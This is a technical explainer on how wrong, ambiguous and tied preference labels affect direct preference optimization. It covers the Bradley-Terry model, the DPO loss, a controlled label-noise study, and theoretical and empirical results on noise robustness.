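# How Wrong and Ambiguous Preference Labels Affect Direct Preference Optimization

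## How DPO learns from preference labels, and how labels go wrong

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between answers. It starts from a model that can already follow instructions and a set of prompts, each with two answers, one of them labelled as better. Training shifts the model towards the answers labelled better and away from the others. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate scoring model on the comparisons, then let the language model generate answers and adjust it to produce higher-scoring ones. Standard DPO trains the language model directly on the labelled pairs, without a scoring model or newly generated answers.

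Developers still use DPO. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, describes one DPO stage on a fixed dataset and a second on answers generated during training. The labels were based on scores from another language model. Labels from language models and from people are often wrong. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, estimate that 20 to 40% of labels are wrong.

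### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Learning from such pairs requires some assumption about how the labels arise. DPO takes its assumption from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that also serves to rank sports teams. Each answer has a hidden score, its reward, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

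P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(reward of A − reward of B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The reward gap is the difference between the two answers' rewards. At a gap of 0, the rater picks either answer half the time. The rater picks the better answer 73% of the time at a gap of 1 and 95% of the time at a gap of 3. The model assumes that gaps add up, so the gap between A and C is the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. If raters prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, the model implies that they prefer A to C about 77.8% of the time. Zhang and Ranganath (2025) give this example in *Preference learning made easy* and point out that real preferences need not behave that way.

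### The loss, and one pair worked through

RLHF looks for the model with the highest average reward, minus a penalty for drifting away from the reference model, the frozen copy from which training starts. A constant called beta sets the size of the penalty. For any given reward, the solution has a known form: take the reference model's probability for each answer, multiply it by e^(reward/beta), and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues read this formula backwards. The reward of an answer must then equal beta times the log of how far its probability has risen over the reference model, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Two answers to the same prompt share that term, so it cancels when one subtracts their rewards. What remains is the margin:

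margin = beta × ([log-probability of chosen now − under the reference model] − [log-probability of rejected now − under the reference model])

DPO puts the margin where Bradley-Terry has the reward gap. The model's implied probability for the label is sigmoid(margin), and the loss on the pair is

loss = −log sigmoid(margin)

averaged over the dataset.

Suppose beta is 0.1, and the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −50 and the rejected one −42. Long texts have tiny probabilities, so numbers of this size are normal. Before training, the margin is zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. Some steps later, the log-probabilities are −49 and −46. The chosen answer has gained 1 and the rejected one has lost 4, so the margin is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, the implied probability of the label is 62%, and the loss is 0.47. The margin is positive even though the rejected answer is still about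 twenty times as probable as the chosen one, because the margin measures only how far training has moved the two log-probabilities relative to each other.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) derives how far DPO should move the two answers' probabilities when a known share p of raters prefers the chosen answer. At the optimum, the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected answer's equals the reference model's ratio times (p / (1 − p))^(1/beta). This makes the target margin equal to the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). If 80% of raters prefer the chosen answer, the target margin is 1.39 whatever beta is. To reach it, the probability ratio must change by a factor of about a million at a beta of 0.1, but only by a factor of 16 at a beta of 0.5. A higher beta therefore keeps the trained model closer to the reference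 model.

Most datasets, however, do not record p. They hold one label per pair, and taking that label at face value amounts to setting p = 1, for which the target margin is infinite. Chen and colleagues warn against confusing one rater's choice with a unanimous preference, but DPO's loss does not distinguish between them. The loss on any one pair keeps falling as the margin grows, whether the label is right or wrong. Only the other pairs, which affect the same model weights, and the end of training limit the margin. In this sense, DPO "treats every reported comparison as correct" (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026, *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*).

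The gradient of the loss determines how hard each pair pulls:

gradient = −beta × sigmoid(−margin) × [gradient of log-probability of chosen − gradient of log-probability of rejected]

A training step moves against this gradient, so the bracketed term pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down. The factor sigmoid(−margin) is the pair's weight, and it equals the model's current probability that the label is reversed.

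| Margin | Implied probability of the label | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | 3.05 | 0.95 |
| −0.5 | 38% | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

At the start of training, every margin is zero, so all pairs have a weight of one half, whether their labels are right or wrong. Later, a pair that the model ranks as labelled, with a margin of 3, gets a twentieth of the weight of a pair that it contradicts by the same amount. This is useful when the labels are correct, because it focuses training on pairs the model still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weight could make the model degenerate. But the weight also rises when the model rightly disagrees with a wrong label. *ROPO* (2024), which proposes a more noise-resistant loss, raises the concern that DPO may amplify errors in this way.

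### Four kinds of label problem

A flip is a label that marks the worse answer as better, and a dataset's noise rate is the share of its pairs with flipped labels. The harm from flips may well depend on which pairs are flipped. Other labels are not flips but still carry no information.

Random flips reverse preference labels without regard to the content of the answers. For example, a faulty script might swap the two answer columns in a random 10% of rows. A pair that contrasts a correct proof with gibberish is then as likely to be mislabeled as a pair of nearly identical poems. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, define random flips as the reversal of each clean label with one fixed probability, and *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) uses the same noise model.

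A close-call flip happens when two answers are nearly equal in quality and the rater picks the slightly worse one. For example, two summaries of a news story may both be accurate, but only one includes a useful date, and a hurried rater picks the other. Researchers simulate this by choosing labels at random, where the probability of preferring the higher-reward answer is sigmoid(reward gap / temperature). A higher temperature moves this probability closer to 50%. Gao and colleagues do this with a large scoring model in place of the true reward. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses the same method for labels that record which of two preferences is stronger, and argues that this is more realistic because annotators disagree most on ambiguous cases.

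In a clear-cut flip, the two answers differ widely in quality and the label favours the worse one. For example, if the question is how many legs a spider has, one answer might correctly give eight while the other gives six in three fluent paragraphs, and the label favours the second. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) lists influences that could produce such a label, including the biases of model judges and superficial cues like length or confident wording.

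A tie is a pair in which neither answer is better. "Paris" and "It is Paris" are equally good replies to a question about the capital of France, and two different wrong dates for the same battle can be equally bad. Luo and colleagues note that annotation software often requires a choice anyway. Neither label on a tie is a flip, so ties do not add to the noise rate, but DPO trains on them as on any other pair. The target margin for a tie is zero, and the loss pushes the model's margin away from zero. Cho and colleagues use "tie" more broadly, for any pair on which the model's current margin gives too little evidence either way, so whether a pair is a tie depends partly on how far training has progressed.

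"Random" describes how errors are spread across a dataset, while "close-call" and "clear-cut" describe the pair that an error affects, so random flips include both kinds. For example, a dataset might have a true reward gap of 0.2 for half its pairs and 3 for the other half. If a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, half of those flips are clear-cut errors. If raters who follow the Bradley-Terry model label the same pairs instead, they pick the worse answer on 45% of the close pairs and 5% of the clear ones. The noise rate is still about a quarter, but nine in ten flips fall on close pairs.

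Those raters' behavior fits DPO's assumptions. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward gap of 0.2 produces nearly as many labels for the worse answer as for the better one, and with enough such labels, the best-fitting margin matches the true gap of 0.2. So a label can favor the worse answer without violating any of DPO's assumptions. Even a raised temperature stays within the model, because it is equivalent to dividing every reward by the same number.

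Random flips on top of Bradley-Terry labels, by contrast, shrink the quality gaps that DPO learns, and the largest gaps shrink the most proportionally. If a quarter of the labels are flipped regardless of content, DPO learns a true gap of 0.2 as 0.10, half its size, and a true gap of 3 as 0.98, a third of its size. Under Bradley-Terry, only 5% of pairs with a gap of 3 have wrong labels, far less than the quarter flipped here.

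There is also a limit to how well anyone could tell the two kinds of error apart afterwards. In the model of Luo and colleagues, a clean label is a Bradley-Terry draw, which a fault may then reverse. If a reversal is as likely as not, the best possible test on a single label errs with probability 1 / (1 + e^|d|), even when the true gap d is known exactly. The error rate is 45% at a gap of 0.2, which is hardly better than guessing, and 5% at a gap of 3. Finding every reversed label in a dataset of n pairs requires gaps on the order of log n, which is about 9 for ten thousand pairs.

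### Win rate and preference accuracy

Experiments on label noise mostly report one of two outcomes, one of which is the win rate, the share of test prompts on which a judge prefers the trained model's answer to a specified opponent's. The judge and opponent vary between studies. Rafailov and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 compare DPO's summaries of Reddit posts with human-written ones, and DPO won about 61% of the time. Gao and colleagues use their scoring model as the judge and the model before DPO as the opponent, so a 61% win rate in their setup would not be comparable. Judges also make mistakes. People and GPT-4 both compared DPO's summaries with those of a model trained by reinforcement learning. GPT-4 agreed with the people in 67 to 70% of cases, depending on its instructions, and the people agreed with one another in 65%.

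Preference accuracy is the share of held-out pairs (pairs not used in training) on which the trained model's margin has the right sign. Guessing gives 50%. When the two answers score the same, *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) gives half credit, while Im and Li count an error and report the error rate instead of the accuracy. Ranking accuracy is a different measure, which counts a pair as correct only if the model gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. The pair worked through above is correct under preference accuracy but not under ranking accuracy. Chen and colleagues found that a range of widely used preference-tuned models had ranking accuracies below 60%.

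Noise in the held-out labels also distorts measured accuracy. A model that orders 90% of pairs correctly will score only 74% if a random fifth of the test labels are flipped.

The two measures can diverge because preference accuracy tests a model on answers already in the dataset, while the win rate tests answers the model writes itself. A margin can grow because the rejected answer has become less probable, and the loss does not require the freed probability to go to a good answer. *Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports this divergence on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations with an assistant. As DPO moved the model away from the reference model, accuracy on held-out pairs kept rising, while the win rate against the reference model peaked and then fell. Chen and colleagues had seen ranking accuracy and win rate rise together early in training and then diverge in the same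 way. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found little to no correlation between DPO's preference accuracy and its win rate across many runs with different values of beta and models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters.

Zhang and Ranganath prove that some form of win rate is the only measure consistent with both the preferences and how often the model produces each answer. Accuracy on fixed pairs doesn't account for that frequency, and the model might almost never write either answer in a pair.

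Win rate counts a narrow win as much as a wide one, so a slight but consistent change in quality can move it a lot. On close pairs, the margins tend to be small, so a little noise can flip their signs and change preference accuracy without making the model's own answers noticeably worse. A ten-point fall in preference accuracy therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed change in win rate.

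## A controlled study of noise rates from 5% to 50%

Gao and colleagues were the first to systematically measure how the win rate falls as the noise rate rises. Because nobody knows for certain which human labels are wrong, they used labels from a large scoring model and treated those as correct. They then corrupted these labels at a chosen rate and trained with DPO on the result.

### The models and the pairs

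The study covers two tasks. In Reddit TL;DR, the model writes a short summary of a forum post, and in Anthropic-Helpful, it writes an assistant's next reply in a conversation. For each task, Gao and colleagues started with T5-Large, a language model with 770 million parameters, which is small by current standards. They first fine-tuned it on example answers, using 117,000 summarized posts for TL;DR and the dataset's preferred replies for Anthropic-Helpful. The fine-tuned model served as the reference model and also generated both answers in every training pair. For each prompt, they sampled eight answers from it and grouped them at random into four pairs.

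The study scores answers with a gold reward model, a T5-XXL with 11 billion parameters trained on each dataset's human preferences. The model takes a prompt and one answer and returns a number. A flip is a label that contradicts the gold model's ordering. The study also uses the gold model to measure the win rate against the starting model.

The "gold" scorer is fallible. In *SLiC-HF*, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) built a scorer of the same size and type for TL;DR, and it agreed with 71% of held-out human labels. A noise rate of zero therefore means only that the labels match the scorer perfectly. This matters less for measuring the effect of noise, because the same scorer sets the labels and judges the outcome, so its mistakes count as correct in both. But the win rates are weak evidence of how much people would like the answers.

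Gao and colleagues ran DPO with a beta of 0.5 and a dropout rate of 0.1 (dropout switches off random parts of the network during training). They repeated each experiment 5 to 10 times with different random seeds.

### Three sources of wrong labels

The random source reverses the gold model's ordering with the same fixed probability on every pair.

The stochastic source mostly flips labels on pairs whose answers have similar gold rewards. It labels the better answer as preferred with probability sigmoid(gap / gamma), where gap is the difference in gold reward between the two answers and gamma is the temperature.

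The Gaussian source simulates an imperfect reward model. It adds a separate random error to each answer's gold score, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation delta, and labels the answer with the higher noisy score as chosen. The order can reverse only when the two errors differ by more than the gap between the gold scores, so these flips are also more common on close pairs.

Gao and colleagues controlled the noise rate indirectly, through gamma and delta. To find the settings for each target rate, they took 1,000 training examples and raised each parameter in steps of 0.01 until the share of flipped labels reached the target. On TL;DR, a noise rate of 20% required a gamma of 0.9 and a rate of 40% required 3.9. The values for Anthropic-Helpful were lower, at 0.53 and 2.45, because its gold gaps are smaller. At high temperatures the noise rate is roughly 1/2 − (average gap)/(4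 × gamma), so the settings for 45% noise imply an average gap of about 1.6 on TL;DR and 1.0 on Anthropic-Helpful.

The stochastic and Gaussian sources produce almost the same noise. Delta stays at roughly 1.6 to 1.8 times gamma across nearly the whole range of noise rates, on both tasks. A normal and a logistic curve with well-matched scales differ by less than one percentage point at any gap, so a pair has nearly the same chance of a flip under either source. The study therefore effectively compares flips that are independent of the gap with flips that depend on it.

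These two kinds differ a lot at low noise rates and very little at high ones. With the TL;DR settings, the chance of a flip works out as follows:

| Source | Gap of 0.2 | Gap of 1.6 | Gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 20% noise | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Stochastic, 20% noise (gamma 0.9) | 44% | 14% | 3% |
| Random, 45% noise | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| Stochastic, 45% noise (gamma 8) | 49% | 45% | 41% |

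### The curve

On both tasks and with all three sources, the win rate fell as the noise rate rose, slowly at first and then steeply. Ten more points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points when noise was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. One would expect this pattern if many preferences keep their direction until the wrong labels nearly balance the right ones.

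At 45% noise, the trained model still beat its starting point on more than half the prompts. At 50%, where the labels carry no information, its win rate fell below half. Gao and colleagues conclude that training on random preferences does harm, but part of the shortfall could come from the scoring rule, which counts ties as losses for the trained model.

The study's abstract mentions only the steep end of the curve, where a ten-point increase in noise can lower the win rate by 30 points. Other researchers have repeated this figure without the range it applies to. For example, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) cite it in *When Human Preferences Flip* as a reason to worry about flips in general. It can't be a general rate, because even a model that started with a perfect win rate would then fall below 50% before the noise rate reached 17%, whereas Gao and colleagues still measured more than 50%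 at a noise rate of 45%.

The steep part of the curve ends at 50% noise, where the labels no longer carry any signal. When noise rises from 20% to 30%, a clear majority of labels are still correct. If real datasets have noise rates of 20 to 40%, as Gao and colleagues estimate, most of them are on the flatter part of the curve, and cleaning one from 30% to 20% noise would raise the win rate by less than ten points in this setup.

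Gao and colleagues tested only one type of language model and one training method, and they never mixed two noise sources. Later tests on other models and data showed both gentler and steeper declines. In one of the steeper cases, Xu and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels, choosing the pairs by features of their answers, and DPO's win rate fell from 87% to 34%.

At equal noise rates, the three sources did not differ significantly in the damage they caused. Gao and colleagues infer that the rate of noise matters but not the type. The evidence that type doesn't matter is weaker than it looks. The sources differ most at low noise rates, where the curve is flat and any difference in harm would be small and hard to detect with 5 to 10 runs. Where the curve is steep, the sources flip almost the same pairs at almost the same rates. Clear-cut flips could therefore still do more or less harm than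 close-call flips.

### Temperature noise as a larger beta

For the stochastic source, one can work out exactly what the noise does when data are unlimited. Suppose every pair of answers gets as many labels as one likes, and the model is flexible enough to fit them. The labels favor the better answer with a frequency of sigmoid(gap / gamma). The target margin is the log-odds of that frequency:

margin = gap / gamma

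Dividing by beta gives the distance by which training shifts the difference between the two log-probabilities:

shift in log-probability difference = gap / (beta × gamma)

Clean Bradley-Terry labels, for which gamma is 1, give the same right-hand side for every pair of answers to a prompt if beta is multiplied by the noisy labels' gamma. Since the probabilities of all answers must sum to one, the two trained models are identical. Each gives an answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times e^(reward / (beta × gamma)), where beta and gamma are the values for the noisy labels.

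*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) derives the general form of this result. The beta in DPO's loss is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model, divided by the scale of the annotators' noise. If beta stays fixed while the noise grows, the implied penalty must grow in proportion, which is the result above. The loss depends only on this ratio, so tuning beta cannot separate the two quantities.

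The table below lists the equivalent values for the beta of 0.5 and the TL;DR temperatures that Gao and colleagues used. The last column shows how far the odds between two answers with an average gap of 1.6 would move in favor of the better one.

| Noise rate | Gamma | Beta with the same effect on clean labels | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.9 | 0.45 | ×35 |
| 30% | 1.75 | 0.88 | ×6.2 |
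| 40% | 3.9 | 1.95 | ×2.3 |
| 45% | 8 | 4 | ×1.5 |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | ×1.03 |

Even at 45% noise, the ideal model moves in the right direction on every pair, though not far. At the 50% noise setting, it would be almost the same as the reference model and would win about half the time. If training does real harm at that setting, the harm must come from fitting a limited number of random labels.

Random flips have no equivalent beta, because they do not shrink all gaps by the same factor.

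In principle, someone who knew gamma could undo the noise by dividing beta by gamma, but they would need more data. By the standard formula for the precision of such an estimate, measuring a gap of 1.6 equally precisely takes about nine times as many labels at a gamma of 3.9 as at a gamma of 1.

The equivalence also applies only to the end point of training. Beta multiplies the gradient, so changing it changes the size of the training steps, whereas changing the annotators' temperature does not do so at the start. Kruzhilov trained a model of 4 billion parameters with plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate and found that it drifted furthest from the reference model at an intermediate beta of 0.002. It drifted less at a beta of 0.01, as theory predicts, but hardly moved at much smaller values because the steps had become too small. Gao and colleagues used adaptive optimizers, which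 rescale the steps and partly hide this effect.

### How often an ideal annotator would disagree

A gamma of 1 describes an annotator who follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with the gold scores as the true rewards. DPO's assumptions already allow for all of this annotator's mistakes, yet Gao and colleagues would count every disagreement with the gold model as noise.

The calibrated settings can be used to estimate how often the ideal annotator, with a gamma of 1, would produce disagreements. On TL;DR, a gamma of 0.9 gives 20% noise and 1.25 gives 25%, so a gamma of 1 would give about 21%. On Anthropic-Helpful, 0.75 gives 25% and 1.06 gives 30%, so a gamma of 1 would give just under 30%.

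Stochastic labels with 5 to 20% noise on TL;DR are therefore more consistent than the labels DPO was designed for. Over that range, the curve shows the effect of label consistency falling from unusually high to the level of an ordinary annotator.

These percentages are close to the rates at which real scoring models disagree with human labels. In *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2023), whose setup Gao and colleagues largely follow, a different scoring model disagreed with human labels on 24% of summary pairs and 30% of dialogue pairs. Much of what the literature reports as label noise could be ordinary inconsistency on close calls, but the match is only suggestive because the human labels cover answers from several models, while the pairs in the noise study come from one. The estimate also assumes that the scale of the gold scores is correct. Doubling every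 score would leave the gold model's orderings unchanged but would make the ideal annotator disagree with them less often. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that an annotator's precision cannot be identified from preferences without a known reward to calibrate against.

### Remedies that failed and one that worked

Gao and colleagues first tried stronger regularization, a common defence against overfitting to bad data. Raising beta did not generally reduce the damage from noise, and on TL;DR it sometimes made the results worse with random and stochastic flips. The equivalence suggests a reason for the stochastic case, since temperature noise already holds the model close to the reference model and a larger beta holds it closer still. The starting value of beta may also have been high, since in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*,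 with a policy of the same size on TL;DR, a coefficient of 0.05 in the corresponding loss gave a better win rate than 0.5. Higher dropout rates hurt performance significantly.

Filtering the data worked better for two of the three noise sources. Gao and colleagues computed a confidence for each pair, sigmoid(gold reward gap), and dropped the pairs below a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 keeps every pair, while 0.8 keeps only those with a gap above 1.39, which removed more than half the data. They did not replace the dropped pairs because collecting new ones is expensive in practice.

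Filtering at a threshold of 0.8 significantly improved the win rate on both tasks at all noise rates when the noise was stochastic or Gaussian. These types of noise are less likely to flip a label as the gap grows, so discarding close pairs removes a disproportionate share of the errors. On TL;DR with 20% stochastic noise, a pair right at the threshold has an 18% chance of a flip, compared with 3% for a pair with a gap of 3. A threshold of 0.99 left too little data to train on.

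Filtering did not help when labels were flipped at random. Every pair has the same chance of being flipped whatever its gap, so the pairs kept and the pairs removed contain the same share of wrong labels. Gao and colleagues confirmed that the noise rate stayed constant at every threshold. The random source therefore serves as a control for the other two. Filtering it removed the same close pairs and the same amount of data but brought no improvement, which suggests that the improvement with the other sources came from removing flips rather than from training on pairs with wide gaps.

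The failure is specific to filters that use only the size of the gap. Comparing the gold model's ordering with the label would have exposed every random flip, but that would have left no noise to study, and nobody has such a model outside an experiment. Even the gap filter used the gold scores, so it identified close pairs exactly, by the same standard later used to evaluate the result. A practitioner has to estimate confidence some other way, for example from the agreement among several reward models, and will sometimes discard clear pairs and keep close ones. The gains from filtering in this study are therefore probably larger than a practitioner could expect from the same thresholds.

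## Why some preferences survive heavy noise and others do not

As long as fewer than half the labels flip, random flips only weaken preferences and do not reverse them. Suppose a share p of raters prefers answer A to answer B, and random flips then hit the labels at a rate e. A label for A is now either an intact label for A or a flipped label for B, so its probability is

p′ = (1 − e) × p + e × (1 − p) = 1/2 + (1 − 2e) × (p − 1/2)

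*Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015) gives this formula for ordinary two-class labels, and *ROPO* proves that the model with the lowest DPO loss on flipped labels assigns A exactly this probability. Flips multiply a preference's distance from an even split by 1 − 2e. Below 50% noise this factor is positive, so the majority still prefers the same response. At 50% every preference becomes an even split, and above 50% every preference reverses.

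When 20% of labels are flipped at random, a preference shared by 90% of raters appears in the data as a 74% preference, and DPO's ideal margin falls from 2.20 to 1.05. A 55% preference becomes 53%, and its ideal margin falls from 0.20 to 0.12. The clear preference loses a larger share of its margin, but the margin that remains is still almost nine times as large as the close preference's. Flips also limit how large the ideal margin can be. If raters are unanimous, it is infinite without noise, but only log(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39, with 20% of labels flipped.

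Experiments with reward models, the scoring models used in RLHF, show margins shrinking in this way. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) randomly swapped between 0 and 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF before training. Accuracy and the average margin did not fall together. The margin had halved when 16.3% of labels were swapped for a model with 86 million parameters, and when 32.6% were swapped for one with 2 billion. The formula predicts that very close preferences lose half their margin at 25% swapped labels and that clearer ones do so sooner. This fits the small model, but the large model's margin shrank less than the formula predicts.

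DPO learns the correct preference order only if the noise rate is below one half for every kind of pair. Suppose the worse answer is longer in a third of the pairs, 60% of those pairs have flipped labels, and all other labels are correct. The overall noise rate is 20%, but DPO learns to prefer the worse answer in that third of the data.

### What a noisy label is worth

If every pair had unlimited labels, preference accuracy would stay flat until noise reached 50%, then drop abruptly to chance. Each pair usually has only one label, so a model has to infer each preference from a limited number of labels on similar pairs, and flipped labels make that preference harder to distinguish from chance.

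When the probability p that a label favors a given response is near one half, an estimate of p from n labels has a random error of roughly 0.5/√n. Flipping labels at rate e multiplies the distance between p and one half by 1 − 2e but leaves the random error about the same. Restoring the original ratio of distance to error takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels, so each noisy label is worth about (1 − 2e)² of a clean one.

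| Noise rate | (1 − 2e)² | Clean labels that 10,000 noisy ones are worth | Noisy labels needed to replace one clean label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.64 | 6,400 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 0.36 | 3,600 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 0.16 | 1,600 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 0.04 | 400 | 25 |
| 45% | 0.01 | 100 | 100 |

The same factor appears in information theory. In *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*, Polyanskiy and Wu (2015) show that when a channel flips a binary signal with probability e, at most a share (1 − 2e)² of the information survives. In machine learning, *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (Van Rooyen and Williamson, 2015) corrects a classifier's loss for flips at a known rate by dividing by 1 − 2e, which also magnifies random errors. The classifier's error still falls with the square root of the number of labels, but it starts higher. The error bound for the corrected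 DPO loss in *Provably Robust DPO* also grows with 1/(1 − 2e).

The rule is an upper limit and is most accurate for close preferences. At 20% noise, the standard formula for statistical information shows that a label on a 90% preference keeps only about 17% of its information about the size of the gap, compared with 36% for a label on a near-tie. Clear preferences still survive because they need so few labels. With 20% of labels flipped at random, a majority vote needs 11 labels to pick the right answer at least 95% of the time for the 90% preference, and about 750 for the 55% preference.

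The table suggests why quality falls slowly and then steeply as noise rises, as Gao and colleagues found for the win rate. The first ten points of noise remove about a third of the data's value, but models usually gain little from the last third of a large dataset. Going from 30% to 40% noise removes three quarters of the remaining value, and going from 40% to 50% removes the rest. The noise rate at which quality starts to fall steeply depends on how much more data there is than the model needs. If 400 clean labels are enough to learn a preference, 10,000 noisy labels are enough at a noise rate of 40%. If it takes 3,600 clean labels, 10,000 noisy ones are enough only up to a noise rate of 20%.

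A large reward-modeling experiment fits the idea that noise mostly increases the amount of data needed. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 simulated labels contradicted the noiseless ones, yet the results followed the same scaling trend as without noise, only slightly less closely. The paper's theory predicts that trend for noisy labels only if there are more comparisons. But the labels came from a Bradley-Terry model, so most of the errors were probably in pairs with similar rewards rather than random flips.

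### A guarantee for short training

When each pair has a single label, a preference can survive noise only if many pairs reflect it and the model represents those pairs similarly. Im and Li (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026) worked out how similar the representations must be. They analyze both random flips and "uncertain" labels, which work like the stochastic source of Gao and colleagues.

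In Im and Li's model, each prompt is a statement with two possible one-token answers. One answer is correct for half the statements (the positive class) and the other for the rest (the negative class). The language model converts each statement into an embedding, a list of d numbers, and a final layer converts the embedding into probabilities for the next token. The proof covers only the training of that final layer, and only while training has not changed the loss very much. Im and Li chose this setting because developers often fine-tune for a small number of steps to avoid overfitting, whereas most earlier theory assumes training until the loss is close to its minimum.

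The analysis treats the embeddings as points on a sphere that cluster around two central directions, one for each class. Concentration, k, measures how tightly the points cluster, and separation is the angle between the two centers. With hundreds of dimensions, the average cosine similarity between a point and its own center is only about 0.06 when k is 1/8, so a typical point lies almost at a right angle to its center. The average rises to about 0.62 when k is 2.

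Every pair has the same weight at the start of DPO, so the first training step moves the final layer along the difference between the average embeddings of the two labelled groups. Flipping a fraction e of the labels at random mixes the groups, which multiplies the length of this difference by 1 − 2e but changes its direction only by chance. *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) uses the same fact to prove that random flips below 50% do not change a classifier built from class averages, given the full distribution of the data. With a finite sample of N statements, chance changes the direction somewhat, and this matters more when flips have shortened the difference. Im and Li derive upper limits on this chance error and on how far the rest of a short training run can turn the boundary between the classes.

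Their theorem states that, with a probability of at least 1 − 4/N − 8/(N²d²), if the noise rate satisfies

e ≤ 1/2 − A × ((2 + k) / k) × √(log N / N)

then the share of new pairs that the model ranks wrongly is at most

B × exp(−d × k² / (5 × (2 + k)))

Here B is a constant, and A depends on the angle between the centers, the concentration and the length of training. The second formula does not include the noise rate, so up to the threshold, the same guarantee holds for noisy and clean labels. Solving the first formula for N shows that the required sample size grows with 1/(1 − 2e)², apart from a logarithmic factor, which is the same rule as before. Raising the noise rate from 20% to 40% multiplies the required sample size by nine. When the clusters are loose, it also grows with 1/k², so halving the concentration quadruples it.

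Im and Li also prove that the expected error at 50% noise is exactly one half, and that the curve is nearly straight around that point. Both results follow because reversing every label in a dataset produces a model with exactly opposite predictions, so the expected error at 60% noise, for example, is one minus the expected error at 40%. They hold for any sample size, concentration or angle.

The guarantee holds only under very strict conditions. The theorem requires at least 25 samples and 64 dimensions, which is easy to satisfy, but it also sets two conditions on the angle. The cosine of half the angle must be less than k / (5 × (k + 2)), which is always below 0.2, so the centers must lie more than about 157 degrees apart. The tangent of half the angle must be no greater than √(log N). Together, the two conditions require more than 26 billion samples, so the guarantee does not formally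 cover any of the experiments that Im and Li ran to test it. Proofs of this kind often have loose constants, and the way the threshold changes with noise, sample size and concentration is more useful than the threshold itself.

The theorem also does not account for the fact that uncertain labels are wrong mostly on close pairs. Im and Li convert the temperature into an upper bound on the noise rate and then reuse the argument for random flips. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, Yu (2026) compared independent flips with flips near ties in a form of reinforcement learning from comparisons. When a quarter of the comparisons were wrong, independent flips made the method collapse, while flips near ties barely affected it. Yu's explanation is that independent flips at that rate halve the expected training signal without making individual labels less variable, whereas flips near ties leave clear comparisons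 with almost their full weight.

### From simulated data to Llama models

Im and Li first tested these predictions on simulated 512-dimensional embeddings. They varied the concentration from 1/8 to 2, the number of training samples from 200 to 2,000, and the noise rate from 0 to 50% in steps of 2.5 percentage points. For each combination, they trained a linear model 100 times and measured its preference accuracy on 2,000 new samples. They ran the tests with DPO's loss, IPO's loss of (margin − 1/2)², and SLiC's loss of max(0, 1 − margin). All three push an initial margin of zero upwards, so the theorem covers them.

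Models trained on tightly clustered data stayed accurate up to high noise rates, then lost accuracy quickly near 50%. With loosely clustered data or small samples, accuracy declined earlier and more evenly. The exponential term in the error bound changes just as sharply, from about 0.47 at a concentration of 1/8, which guarantees almost nothing, to 0.00004 at a concentration of 1/2. These figures leave out the bound's constant and its strict conditions.

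The tests on real language models used two of Anthropic's persona datasets, which are collections of short statements that reflect or contradict a trait. The two traits were a desire to remove safety precautions and a willingness to make acausal trades, which are deals between parties that cannot communicate and have to reason about what the other would do. Im and Li chose these datasets because their labels are cleaner than those of HH-RLHF. They measured separation as the distance between the average embedding of the statements that reflect the trait and the average embedding of those that contradict it. In Llama-3.1-8B, this distance was 5.1 for safety precautions and 18.3 for acausal trades.

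The uncertain labels were created by training a linear classifier on the embeddings and treating its scores as the true rewards. Reaching the same noise rate took a temperature five to six times as high for the acausal-trade data as for the safety data, which is another sign that the two acausal-trade classes are further apart.

Im and Li fine-tuned all of the model's weights on 90% of each dataset for two passes, with a beta of 0.1, and tested the model on the remaining 10%. They averaged each result over 10 runs. With all three losses, accuracy on the acausal-trade data stayed high up to a larger noise rate than accuracy on the safety data, then fell more steeply towards 50%. Accuracy on the safety data declined almost linearly. The pattern therefore also holds when training changes the embeddings, a case the proof does not cover.

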